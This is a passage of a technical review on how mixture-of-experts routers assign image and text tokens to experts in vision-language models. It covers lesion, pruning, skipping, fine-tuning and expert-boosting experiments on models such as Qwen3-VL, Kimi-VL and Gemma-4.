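Some of the gap between routing and response may come from the method. If the load is even, each expert receives half of the pictures in the four-expert version and an eighth in the 16-expert version. The forced test also gives each expert the remaining pictures. Like the railings in the toy example, these are pictures the expert had little training on, and its response to them does not normally affect the model's output. Repeating the regression with only the pictures the router sends to each expert would show whether the mismatch persists in normal use.

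The length of an output is also a coarse summary. Each output in the four-expert version has 128 numbers, which the regression reduces to a single length. Outputs of equal length, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3) in a two-number case, could have quite different effects on later layers.

Still, the size of an expert's response is some indication of how well the expert suits its input. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) and *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) remove the router and select experts by the size of their internal responses. The language models in the first paper, which had up to four billion parameters, outperformed ordinary mixtures of experts.

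Lo and colleagues found that ordinary routers sometimes behave as if they followed the same rule. When they sent each token through every expert, the two experts that Mixtral's router had chosen usually produced the largest outputs. The tendency was weaker in DeepSeekMoE and absent in Grok-1. Tangtartharakul and Storrs found no linear relation between router score and response size, but they compared different pictures within one expert, whereas Lo and colleagues compared different experts on one token. The two findings are compatible because an expert can produce a larger output than any other expert for every token it receives and still respond most strongly to the tokens with the lowest router scores.

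### Similar information in different experts

Tangtartharakul and Storrs also tested what each expert's full output contains. For each expert, they trained simple classifiers on its outputs to distinguish every pair of classes. In the example model, the classifiers could separate animals from vehicles using the outputs of any of the four experts, and could separate classes within each group less well. The pattern was very similar across experts, both on STL10 and on 27 broader categories from THINGS.

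Experts can therefore receive different pictures, respond most strongly to different features and still hold much the same information about class. This is evidence against assuming that experts process pictures differently because the router sends them different ones. But the three shared blocks may have made the classes easy to separate before any expert received the picture. Training the same classifiers on the output of those blocks would show how much the experts contribute.

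The researchers trained ten models of each size from different random starts to find out which preferences recur. For each expert, they measured how far apart its outputs were for every pair of the 1,854 objects, then grouped experts with similar patterns of distances. Two groups fitted the data best. One group responded most to animals and other organic, irregularly textured things, and the other to artificial objects with geometric shapes. This split was the main one with 4, 8 and 16 experts.

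The split between animals and vehicles is stable, but its cause is uncertain. Animals also differ from vehicles in texture and outline, so "animate" could be a stand-in for "irregular texture", much as "deer" was for grain. A training set of animals and vehicles also makes this the most obvious division to learn. Models trained on landscapes or documents might divide their experts differently.

Patch routing could also change the result, because a whole picture usually shows whether its subject is an animal, while a single patch may show only fur or grass. The experts in large vision-language models also have far more capacity than the ones in this study.

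### ASCII art and the image experts of large models

Ge and colleagues tested whether the vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 respond to depicted shapes regardless of format. ASCII art is useful for this test because its pictures are made of keyboard characters, which enter the model as text tokens.

The researchers used 300 drawings and compared how often the router chose vision-exclusive experts for different inputs. A value of 1 is the rate if the router used all experts equally:

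| Input | Selections of vision-exclusive experts, relative to uniform |
|---|---|
| Photographs, or ASCII art turned into an image | 1.3 to 4.6 |
| ASCII art as text | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Ordinary text in a prompt with a picture | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The router sends these experts runs of characters that do not form language, whether or not the characters depict anything. Ge and colleagues tested whether the shapes explained the high rate for ASCII art by shuffling the characters within each line, which destroys the drawing but keeps the same characters. Routing hardly changed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between intact and shuffled drawings was 0.011 to 0.014 bits, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 bits between ASCII art and any other kind of text.

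One weakness of the test is that Qwen3-VL identified only 31.7% of the drawings when it received them as text, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its token vectors may therefore contain little shape information for the router to use. The study's 48 simpler shapes would make a stronger test, since the model recognised 56% of them when they were presented as text. Even so, the result shows that "vision-exclusive" describes a contrast with ordinary prose, since unusual text reaches these experts about as often as chance would predict.

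An expert could also receive image patches that hold little information, or produce almost no output. Ge and colleagues checked both possibilities in Qwen3-VL. They traced image tokens back to their patches on a test where the model must find a small object in a large picture. Patches inside the box around the target went to vision-exclusive experts at 2.7 times the uniform rate, and background patches at 2.3 times. The load on these experts also rose with the amount of detail in the patch, but so did the load on dual-use experts, so sensitivity to detail does not distinguish the two groups.

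Vision-exclusive experts produced outputs of ordinary size. On 2,560 image tokens, their outputs averaged 17.5% of the length of their inputs, compared with 19.1% for the dual-use experts most used for images and 16.4% for all experts. Their outputs were also no more similar to one another than those of arbitrary experts. So these experts do contribute to the processing of informative patches, but the measurements give no sign that they share a special visual function. Lesion experiments can test whether the model needs their contribution.

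### Routing and the geometry of token vectors

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing reflects how a model arranges its token vectors, and not necessarily what its experts are good at. Their starting point is that the router is a single matrix $P$. For two tokens with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

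where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the most that $P$ can stretch any vector. If that factor is 2 and the vectors are 0.05 apart, the two lists of scores are at most 0.1 apart. Tokens with nearly equal vectors therefore get nearly equal scores, whatever the experts compute. They usually go to the same experts too, although a small difference can swap two experts with almost tied scores.

The researchers confirmed this with pairs of tokens from web text in five language models. Pairs with similar vectors always had similar scores, but so did some pairs with dissimilar vectors, because vectors can differ in ways the router ignores. The abstract calls similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the measurements support only the claim that they are sufficient.

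Because very different tokens can reach the same expert, a single label may cover only part of what the expert receives. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026, *RouterInterp*) found this in the language model gpt-oss-20b. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks token vectors into many narrow features, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, whereas random features would fall into about 16.6 and those of an expert on one narrow subject into only one. A broad subject such as medicine could span several groups, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones.

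*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines experts that several subjects share and finds neurons that only one subject uses. Dual-use experts might likewise have separate neurons for images and text.

### Load balancing and the direction between images and text

Wang and colleagues also worked out how a balancing loss should change the router. They write each token as $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the average of all tokens and $\xi_i$ is the token's difference from that average. If $\mu$ raised one expert's score above the others', the router would favour that expert for every token. For small scores, perfect balance therefore requires $\mu$ to add the same amount to every expert's score, so that it no longer affects which expert is chosen.

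The same calculation applies to a mixture of images and text. Let a fraction $a$ of the tokens be image tokens, and let $u_e$ and $v_e$ be the amounts by which the average image vector and the average text vector raise expert $e$'s score, relative to the other experts. Balancing all tokens together requires

$$a\,u_e + (1-a)\,v_e = 0$$

If 80% of the tokens are image tokens and the average image vector raises an expert's score by 0.1, the average text vector must lower it by 0.4, four times as much. Balancing each modality separately requires both $u_e$ and $v_e$ to be zero, so the router can no longer use the average difference between images and text. This agrees with results from Wu and colleagues' small models, where separate balancing removed most of the split.

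Real routers must also serve the main task, so they only partly follow this rule. In gpt-oss-20b, which used an auxiliary loss, Wang and colleagues found that the router had weakened the direction that tokens share. They did not find this in two models with bias-based balancing, but those models also used a different optimiser, so balancing may not be the only reason for the difference.

### How far the argument applies to image patches

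The inequality holds for any vectors and any router that is a single matrix, so it applies to image patches in V-MoE, LIMoE and most large vision-language models. It is also consistent with V-MoE's shift from grouping patches by position to grouping them by class, since vectors in later layers contain more information about the object.

*Routing Matters in MoE* measured how clearly token vectors separate into classes in a language model and an image generator. It divided the typical distance between classes by the typical distance within a class and obtained 19.3 for language but only 0.75 for images. By this measure, image patches don't form distinct groups, so a router that follows geometry would have no clear gaps at which to divide them.

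However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. The language model received only class names, so its inputs could vary little within a class, while the patches came from pictures with varied contents and backgrounds. A fairer test would use whole sentences about each class.

The same study replaced the image generator's learned router with k-means clustering, which sends each token to the expert with the nearest cluster centre. This improved the images substantially. The clustering uses only distances between vectors, not information about the experts' abilities, so geometry alone can be a good basis for routing patches.

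Some of the evidence from language models has little bearing on models that only process images. Wang and colleagues found that two models' solutions to the same mathematics problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems. They also found that expert use during a long answer was hard to predict from the prompt. Both findings concern generated answers, whereas image patches in an image-only model are always part of the prompt.

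Context probably affects the routing of image patches as it does the routing of text. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday and programming text in the first layer, but to increasingly different ones in later layers. Attention changes patch vectors according to context, as it does word vectors, so identical patches could go to different experts in different pictures.

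Experts are not interchangeable, even when routing follows geometry. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) studied six models, including Gemma-4, as language models. The token vectors sent to different experts overlapped heavily, and the distance between experts was about as large as the variation within one. Yet the experts the router chose matched each token better than comparable alternatives, which typically left 28% more of the token's vector unexplained.

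Marsili and colleagues conclude that multimodal models develop specialists for subjects and visual concepts. Their routing data are also compatible with the geometry argument, because a router will separate medical scans from satellite images if their vectors differ. The experts' own weights determine whether they also have different abilities. Tangtartharakul and Storrs's forced test could address this in a large model by sending patches from every subject through every expert and comparing the full outputs.

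## What happens when experts are removed or routing is changed

The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL receive informative patches and produce outputs of ordinary size, but the model may not need those outputs. To find out, researchers remove experts from a trained model or change where its router sends tokens, then measure which abilities get worse. Ge and colleagues call the removal a "lesion".

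### Ways to intervene

The methods differ in what a token gets in place of its usual expert. In the earlier toy example, the router chose experts 1 and 2 out of four, and the layer returned (0.644, 0.474). The first number came from expert 1 and the second from expert 2.

| Intervention | Effect on this token | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random routing | Noise picks any two of the four experts | Does it matter which experts process the token? |
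| Re-routing, expert 1 removed | The token goes to experts 2 and 3 | Can the next-best expert stand in? |
| Zeroing, expert 1 removed | The layer returns only (0, 0.474) | Does the model need the output at all? |

Removing a dual-use expert takes it away from both image and text tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from either or both. Ge and colleagues therefore also ran scoped lesions, which remove an expert only at image positions or only at text positions. Text positions include the question and the answer the model generates.

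Removing many experts can damage a model whichever experts they are, so the effect of removing a particular group needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from each layer. If both removals lower the score by 5 points, the loss is not evidence that the group has a special role. The comparison also helps when removing the group doesn't lower the score, because a drop after the random removal shows that the tests can detect damage.

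A random set with the same number of experts as the group can receive very different shares of image and text selections. Qwen3-VL's 727 vision-exclusive experts receive a quarter of image selections and almost no text selections. A random 727 of the other experts would receive about 10% of image selections and 13% of text selections. Removing the random set therefore disturbs text much more, which alone could make its removal more harmful.

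### Early tests in V-MoE and LIMoE

In 2021, Riquelme and colleagues took a trained V-MoE-L/16, which sends each patch to two experts, and replaced one router at a time with random noise. This did serious harm in the last two expert layers, blocks 21 and 23, especially in block 21. It did little harm in most other layers, though block 9 was an exception. The experts in the last two layers must differ in ways the model relies on, because random routing would not have mattered if they were near copies of one another.

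Noise also changes the sizes of the routing weights, which could itself hurt performance. Shuffling the weights among the experts instead, which keeps their usual sizes, also hurt performance.

A further test randomised every router from the bottom of the network up to a chosen layer. Performance fell quickly as the test included more layers. Later layers can apparently make up for one layer of misrouted patches, but not for several in a row. A single early router can therefore look unimportant even though performance depends on most of the early routing being right.

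Trained V-MoE models can tolerate changes in the number of experts used per patch. A small model trained with one expert per patch improved when run with two or three. Another model, trained with two, did about as well when run with one as a model trained with one from the start.

Mustafa and colleagues removed experts from two small LIMoE models with 32 experts per layer. For each modality, they ranked the experts by the share of that modality's tokens each had processed late in training, and removed those with the smallest shares first. LIMoE encodes captions and pictures in separate passes, so they could remove different experts for each. Zero-shot accuracy held up with only about four experts per layer left for captions, but it fell as they removed more experts for pictures.

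The text result mostly confirms the routing record, because the removed experts had processed almost no text. One of the two models also had a threshold that pushed text towards about four experts. The image result is more informative because it shows that performance on images depended on the experts that images were routed to. In LIMoE, every patch contributes directly to the final image vector, so a badly processed patch affects the result.

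Removing experts raises the weights of the remaining ones if the softmax covers only those experts. In the toy example, removing expert 1 would raise expert 2's weight from 0.237 to 0.665. In these experiments, keeping the original weights gave much better accuracy when the researchers removed many experts. Some of the damage in a removal experiment can therefore come from the altered weights rather than the missing experts.

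### Removing the image experts of large models

In November 2026, Ge and colleagues ran lesion experiments on Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4. Their five main tests have 120 questions each and cover imagined objects, fine visual differences, small objects, details in high-resolution pictures, and text in images. The table gives the average change in accuracy on these tests, in percentage points. The dual-use experts again come from the 16 busiest image experts in each layer, or the eight busiest in Kimi-VL.

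| Experts removed | Positions | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vision-exclusive experts | all | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random sets of the same size | all | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Dual-use experts | all | −37.5 | −2.8 | −13.5 |
| Dual-use experts | image | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use experts | text | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| Every routed expert, zeroed | image | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
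| Every routed expert, zeroed | text | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

None of the three models needed its vision-exclusive experts for these tests. In Qwen3-VL, zeroing the 727 experts had much the same effect as re-routing around them, so the model did not depend on substitute experts. Removing random sets of experts lowered scores on small objects and fine details by 5 to 6 points, so the tests could detect damage of that size.

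In Qwen3-VL, the 424 dual-use experts handle about as much image traffic as the 344 vision-exclusive experts among the busiest 16 per layer. Over eight image tests, including three harder ones, removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered scores by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered them by 31.5. The amount of image traffic an expert handles is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

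Nearly all of the damage came from removing experts at text positions. Across the same eight tests, removing the 424 experts only at text positions lowered scores by 30.0 points, compared with 1.0 point when they were removed only at image positions. Removing them at text positions also lowered scores by 22 points on a set of school science questions without pictures, so the model needs these experts to answer questions in general. The loss on picture tests may understate the damage, because removing the experts at both text and image positions reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no test for imagined objects from 92.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

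Ge and colleagues also removed the 768 experts that text used most. This hurt performance on small objects and fine details about as much as removing the dual-use experts did, but accuracy on imagined objects fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 38.3 for the dual-use set. Heavy use by text therefore does not fully explain why the dual-use experts matter. Answering some questions about pictures seems to depend on experts that both text and images use heavily.

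Kimi-VL has no comparably important group. Removing its 159 dual-use experts lowered performance by 2.8 points, while zeroing every routed expert at text positions lowered it by 37.2. Its text processing may be spread more evenly across the routed experts, and its two always-on experts still process every token.

### Processing image tokens without routed experts

In the Qwen3-VL sample, where most tokens are image tokens, zeroing every routed expert at image positions removed about 95% of the expert computation on the prompt, but the model lost only 3 points.

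Most of that loss came from reading text in images, where accuracy fell by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55.0 in Gemma-4. The average change over the other four tests was −0.8 points in Qwen3-VL, +1.7 in Kimi-VL and −18.1 in Gemma-4. Reading may need more processing inside the language model because the model has to turn letter shapes into words from its vocabulary, though Ge and colleagues did not test this explanation.

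Reading does not clearly depend on particular experts. Ge and colleagues re-routed Qwen3-VL's image tokens away from the 32 busiest image experts in each layer, which handle half of all image selections. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the main reading test but fell by 7.5 points on a harder test that also includes text in images. The drop may mean that the substitute experts were not good enough for the harder test.

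When the routed experts are zeroed at image tokens, other parts of the model still process the picture. The vision encoder has already analysed it, and attention still moves information between image tokens and from them to the question and answer, where the experts still run. Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 also have always-on parts. A small loss from zeroing therefore does not mean that images need little processing, since much of it can happen in these other places.

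It is not known why Gemma-4 depends more than the other two models on its experts at image positions. It concentrates image tokens on fewer experts than they do, but narrow routing alone does not explain the difference. Kimi-VL routes images about as narrowly when its balancing bias is off, and zeroing its experts at image positions then lowers its score by 3.8 points. Gemma-4 also uses far fewer tokens per picture, so each token may carry more information that the model cannot recover elsewhere. Zeroing Gemma-4's experts again with different numbers of image tokens per picture would test this.

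The tests are too small to rule out modest effects. With 120 questions, one answer changes a score by 0.8 points. If a lesion changed one answer in 20 across the five tests, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a true loss of 1 or 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Most of the tests also require only a short answer. On captions, zeroing every expert at Qwen3-VL's image positions raised the loss by 0.14 nats per word piece, which raises perplexity by about 15%. Long descriptions may therefore degrade more than multiple-choice answers.

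An expert that a trained model can do without may still have been useful during training, because experts affect what the rest of the network learns. A model trained without the vision-exclusive experts might have a worse encoder connection or worse attention layers. The lesions measure only how much the trained model depends on the removed experts. Comparing models trained with and without a large pool of experts for image tokens would show what the pool contributed to learning.

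### Skipping experts token by token

If image tokens need little expert computation, a model should be able to skip much of it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoDES*, developed a method that decides separately for each token which of its chosen experts to run. It gives expert $i$ in layer $l$ the importance

$$s_i^{(l)} = \alpha^{(l)}\,\pi_i^{(l)}$$

where $\pi_i^{(l)}$ is the router's probability for the expert, and $\alpha^{(l)}$ measures how much the model's output changes when the whole layer skips its experts. The model runs an expert only if its importance reaches a threshold, and image and text tokens have different thresholds. Suppose an expert has a probability of 0.05 in a layer with a factor of 0.2, so its importance is 0.01. With a text threshold of 0.008 and an image threshold of 0.02, the model would run the expert for a text token but skip it for an image token.

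Qwen3-VL kept 97.33% of its performance on 13 image and video tests when a new method skipped 88% of its expert computations, leaving about one expert per token instead of eight. Earlier skipping methods, which ignore modality, kept at most 86.66%. With the new method, the model processed prompts 2.16 times as fast as the full model.

This agrees well with the lesion results in Qwen3-VL. At 18 image tokens per text token, a model could skip 88% of its expert computations by skipping 93% of those for image tokens and none for text. Huang and colleagues also found that the feed-forward layers in Kimi-VL change the direction of image vectors less than that of text vectors, which they attribute to image vectors being closer to perpendicular to the layers' weights. Smaller changes are easier to remove without harming performance, although size alone does not determine whether a change matters.

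Reducing the number of experts per token in Kimi-VL hurt most in the early layers, whereas random routing in V-MoE hurt most in the last two. These findings seem to conflict, but the interventions differ. Random routing still gives each patch two experts, while reducing the number of experts removes some expert outputs. Early layers may need expert computation without depending much on which experts provide it. The models and tasks also differ, so a fair comparison would apply both interventions to the same network.

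Tan and colleagues go further and remove the image tokens partway through the network, so later layers cannot attend to them either. Qwen3-VL kept 97.91% of its performance on six tests and ran 1.69 times as fast. The text tokens must therefore already hold most of the image information they need by the later layers. The six tests do not include the main reading test from the lesion study, so they may not measure the ability most likely to decline.

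### Pruning experts permanently

Skipping experts saves computation but keeps them all in memory. Pruning deletes experts, so the same remaining set must process every later input.

Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, measures an expert's importance by how much the layer's output changes when the expert is missing and the weights of the others adjust. The method calculates this separately for text tokens and for image tokens that text rarely attends to. It then ranks the experts by

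$$s = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{text}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{ignored}}$$

where each $z$ is the importance relative to the layer's average, after taking logarithms, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method deletes the experts with the lowest scores first. It thus protects experts that matter for text and targets those that mainly process unattended parts of pictures.

Kim compared the results with those of REAP, a pruning method that treats all tokens alike. The figures are the average share of the original performance retained on 11 tests, eight with images and three with text only. InternVL3.5 is another vision-language model with 128 experts per layer.

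| Model | Modality-aware, 25% removed | REAP, 25% removed | Modality-aware, 50% removed | REAP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 97.7% | 93.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96.6% | 94.8% | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 86.7% | 80.9% |

Separating image and text tokens clearly helped when Kim deleted half of the experts in InternVL3.5. The model scored 76.7% on questions about charts with the full method, but only 41.2% without this separation. In some layers, an expert's importance for text was almost unrelated to its importance for images, with rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.05.

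Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler rule. They removed Qwen3-VL's 727 vision-exclusive experts and its 727 least-used ones, 24% of the pool in total. No test score fell by more than 5 points, whereas removing a random quarter lowered the score on small objects by 11.6 points. Kim's results suggest that harder tests might reveal more damage. The only text test in the lesion study was so easy that the intact model scored 98.5%. When the modality-aware method deleted a quarter of Qwen3-VL's experts, accuracy on a demanding test of general knowledge fell from 79.0% to 68.7%, though the two methods removed different experts.

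Experts that process unattended image regions are not always safe to delete. With $\alpha$ at 0.7 instead of 0.3, Qwen3-VL kept only 29% of its performance after losing a quarter of its experts. In the lesions, the model hardly needed experts at image positions, but pruning removes an expert at text positions too. With little weight on text, the method may delete experts that process backgrounds but are also essential for the answer.

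Kim also found that removing an expert changed the model's predictions up to 29 times as much at image positions as at text positions. But the model never uses its next-word predictions at image positions, so large changes there can leave the answer intact. Measuring damage by the change at every position would therefore overstate the importance of image experts.

The material used to measure experts' importance also matters. Kim first used photographs with conversations, and removing half of Qwen3-VL's experts lowered its score on charts from 85.3% to 69.6%. With so many experts gone, the remaining ones could no longer replace them. When the sample also included charts with written reasoning, the score after removal was 83.5%. Some experts are evidently much more useful for charts than others, though this result does not separate their role in processing the image from their role in reasoning.

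### Fine-tuning selected experts

Marsili and colleagues tested the value of their subject labels by training Qwen3-VL on mathematics, then medicine, then satellite images, with 4,000 examples of each. At each stage they updated the experts that ExpertLens had labelled for that subject, along with the router, attention and output layers, and froze the other experts and the vision encoder. This changed between 21.7% and 47.0% of the model's parameters.

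They compared it with full fine-tuning and with updating equally many random experts, either from the whole pool or only from experts without the label. Accuracy on each subject at the end of its training stage was:

| Experts updated | Mathematics | Medicine | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Labelled for the subject | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
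| Random, from the whole pool | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

Selective training matched full fine-tuning and took a quarter of the time on average, but the comparison with random experts weakens the evidence that experts specialise. The gap between labelled and random experts was 3.8 points in mathematics, 1.7 in medicine and 0.6 in satellite images.

In mathematics, random sets without any labelled experts did as well as the labelled sets, which further complicates the result. About 45% of the pool carries the mathematics label, so a random set from the whole pool should contain a similar share. If the labels identified the useful experts, that set should have done better than one with no labelled experts, but it did worse. This suggests that differences between training runs or some other property of the sets affected the scores. In medicine and satellite images, the sets without labelled experts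 did worse than the labelled ones, as specialisation would predict.

Much of the improvement in mathematics also depended on changing the router. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts gave 52.2%, and training the router as well gave 63.4%. Overall results were similar in Kimi-VL, where selective training averaged 48.0% across the subjects, compared with 47.4% for full fine-tuning and 45.0% for training randomly chosen experts.

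Fine-tuning a set of experts can be a good way to add new skills even if the original model can do without those experts, because training changes what they compute. Removing the experts labelled "medical" and measuring accuracy on each subject would test whether the original model depends on them.

### Boosting experts for mathematics

Routing might also cause failures by sending tokens to experts poorly suited to the task. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Qwen3-VL solves some mathematics problems as text but fails on the same problems as pictures of the text. The model solved 92.8% of 500 problems in text form and 87.4% to 89.0% in three picture versions. For the problems it solved only as text, 68 to 73% of its failures on the pictures came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading.

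Xu and colleagues first checked whether the model represents pictures and text in compatible ways. They showed it a picture of a digit followed by the rest of a sum in text, such as a 3 followed by "+ 2 =". At the image positions, they subtracted the vector for the written digit 3 and added the vector for another digit. In layers 8 to 42, the answer changed to match the new digit more than 90% of the time. The model could therefore use text-derived information at image positions, so a mismatch between the two formats is an unlikely explanation for the reasoning errors.

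Xu and colleagues found that the experts the router chose much more often for mathematics than for general text were mostly in the middle layers, while those it chose more often for pictures of text were mostly in the early and late layers. The picture version whose middle-layer routing differed most from that of the text version also had the lowest accuracy. They propose that the router chooses the experts needed for reasoning less often when the input is a picture.

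That correlation is weak evidence by itself. It rests on three picture versions, and the number of problems solved differs by only four out of 500 from one version to the next. A picture that is harder to process could also change the routing and reduce accuracy without the routing causing the errors.

The intervention is a better test. Xu and colleagues raised the router scores of the mathematics experts by a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation of all scores in the layer:

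$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sd}(r)$$

If an expert scores 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, the boost raises the expert's score to 1.1. The router can still select other experts if their scores are high enough. A control experiment applies the same boost to an equal number of random experts, to account for the effect of disturbing the router. Boosting the mathematics experts improved results in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Llama 4 Scout by up to 3.17%.

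A gain from boosting the mathematics experts is compatible with the lesion results because those experts are not the vision-exclusive ones. The gain suggests that the router sometimes doesn't choose the best experts, which agrees with the small gains language models get when routers and experts are more closely aligned. The lesions suggest that the boost is likely to help at text positions, where Qwen3-VL writes out its reasoning and depends most on its experts. It may also help at image positions, because solving a problem in a picture requires reading, the ability that suffers most when experts are removed there. Boosting the mathematics experts only at image positions, and then only at text positions, would separate the two effects.
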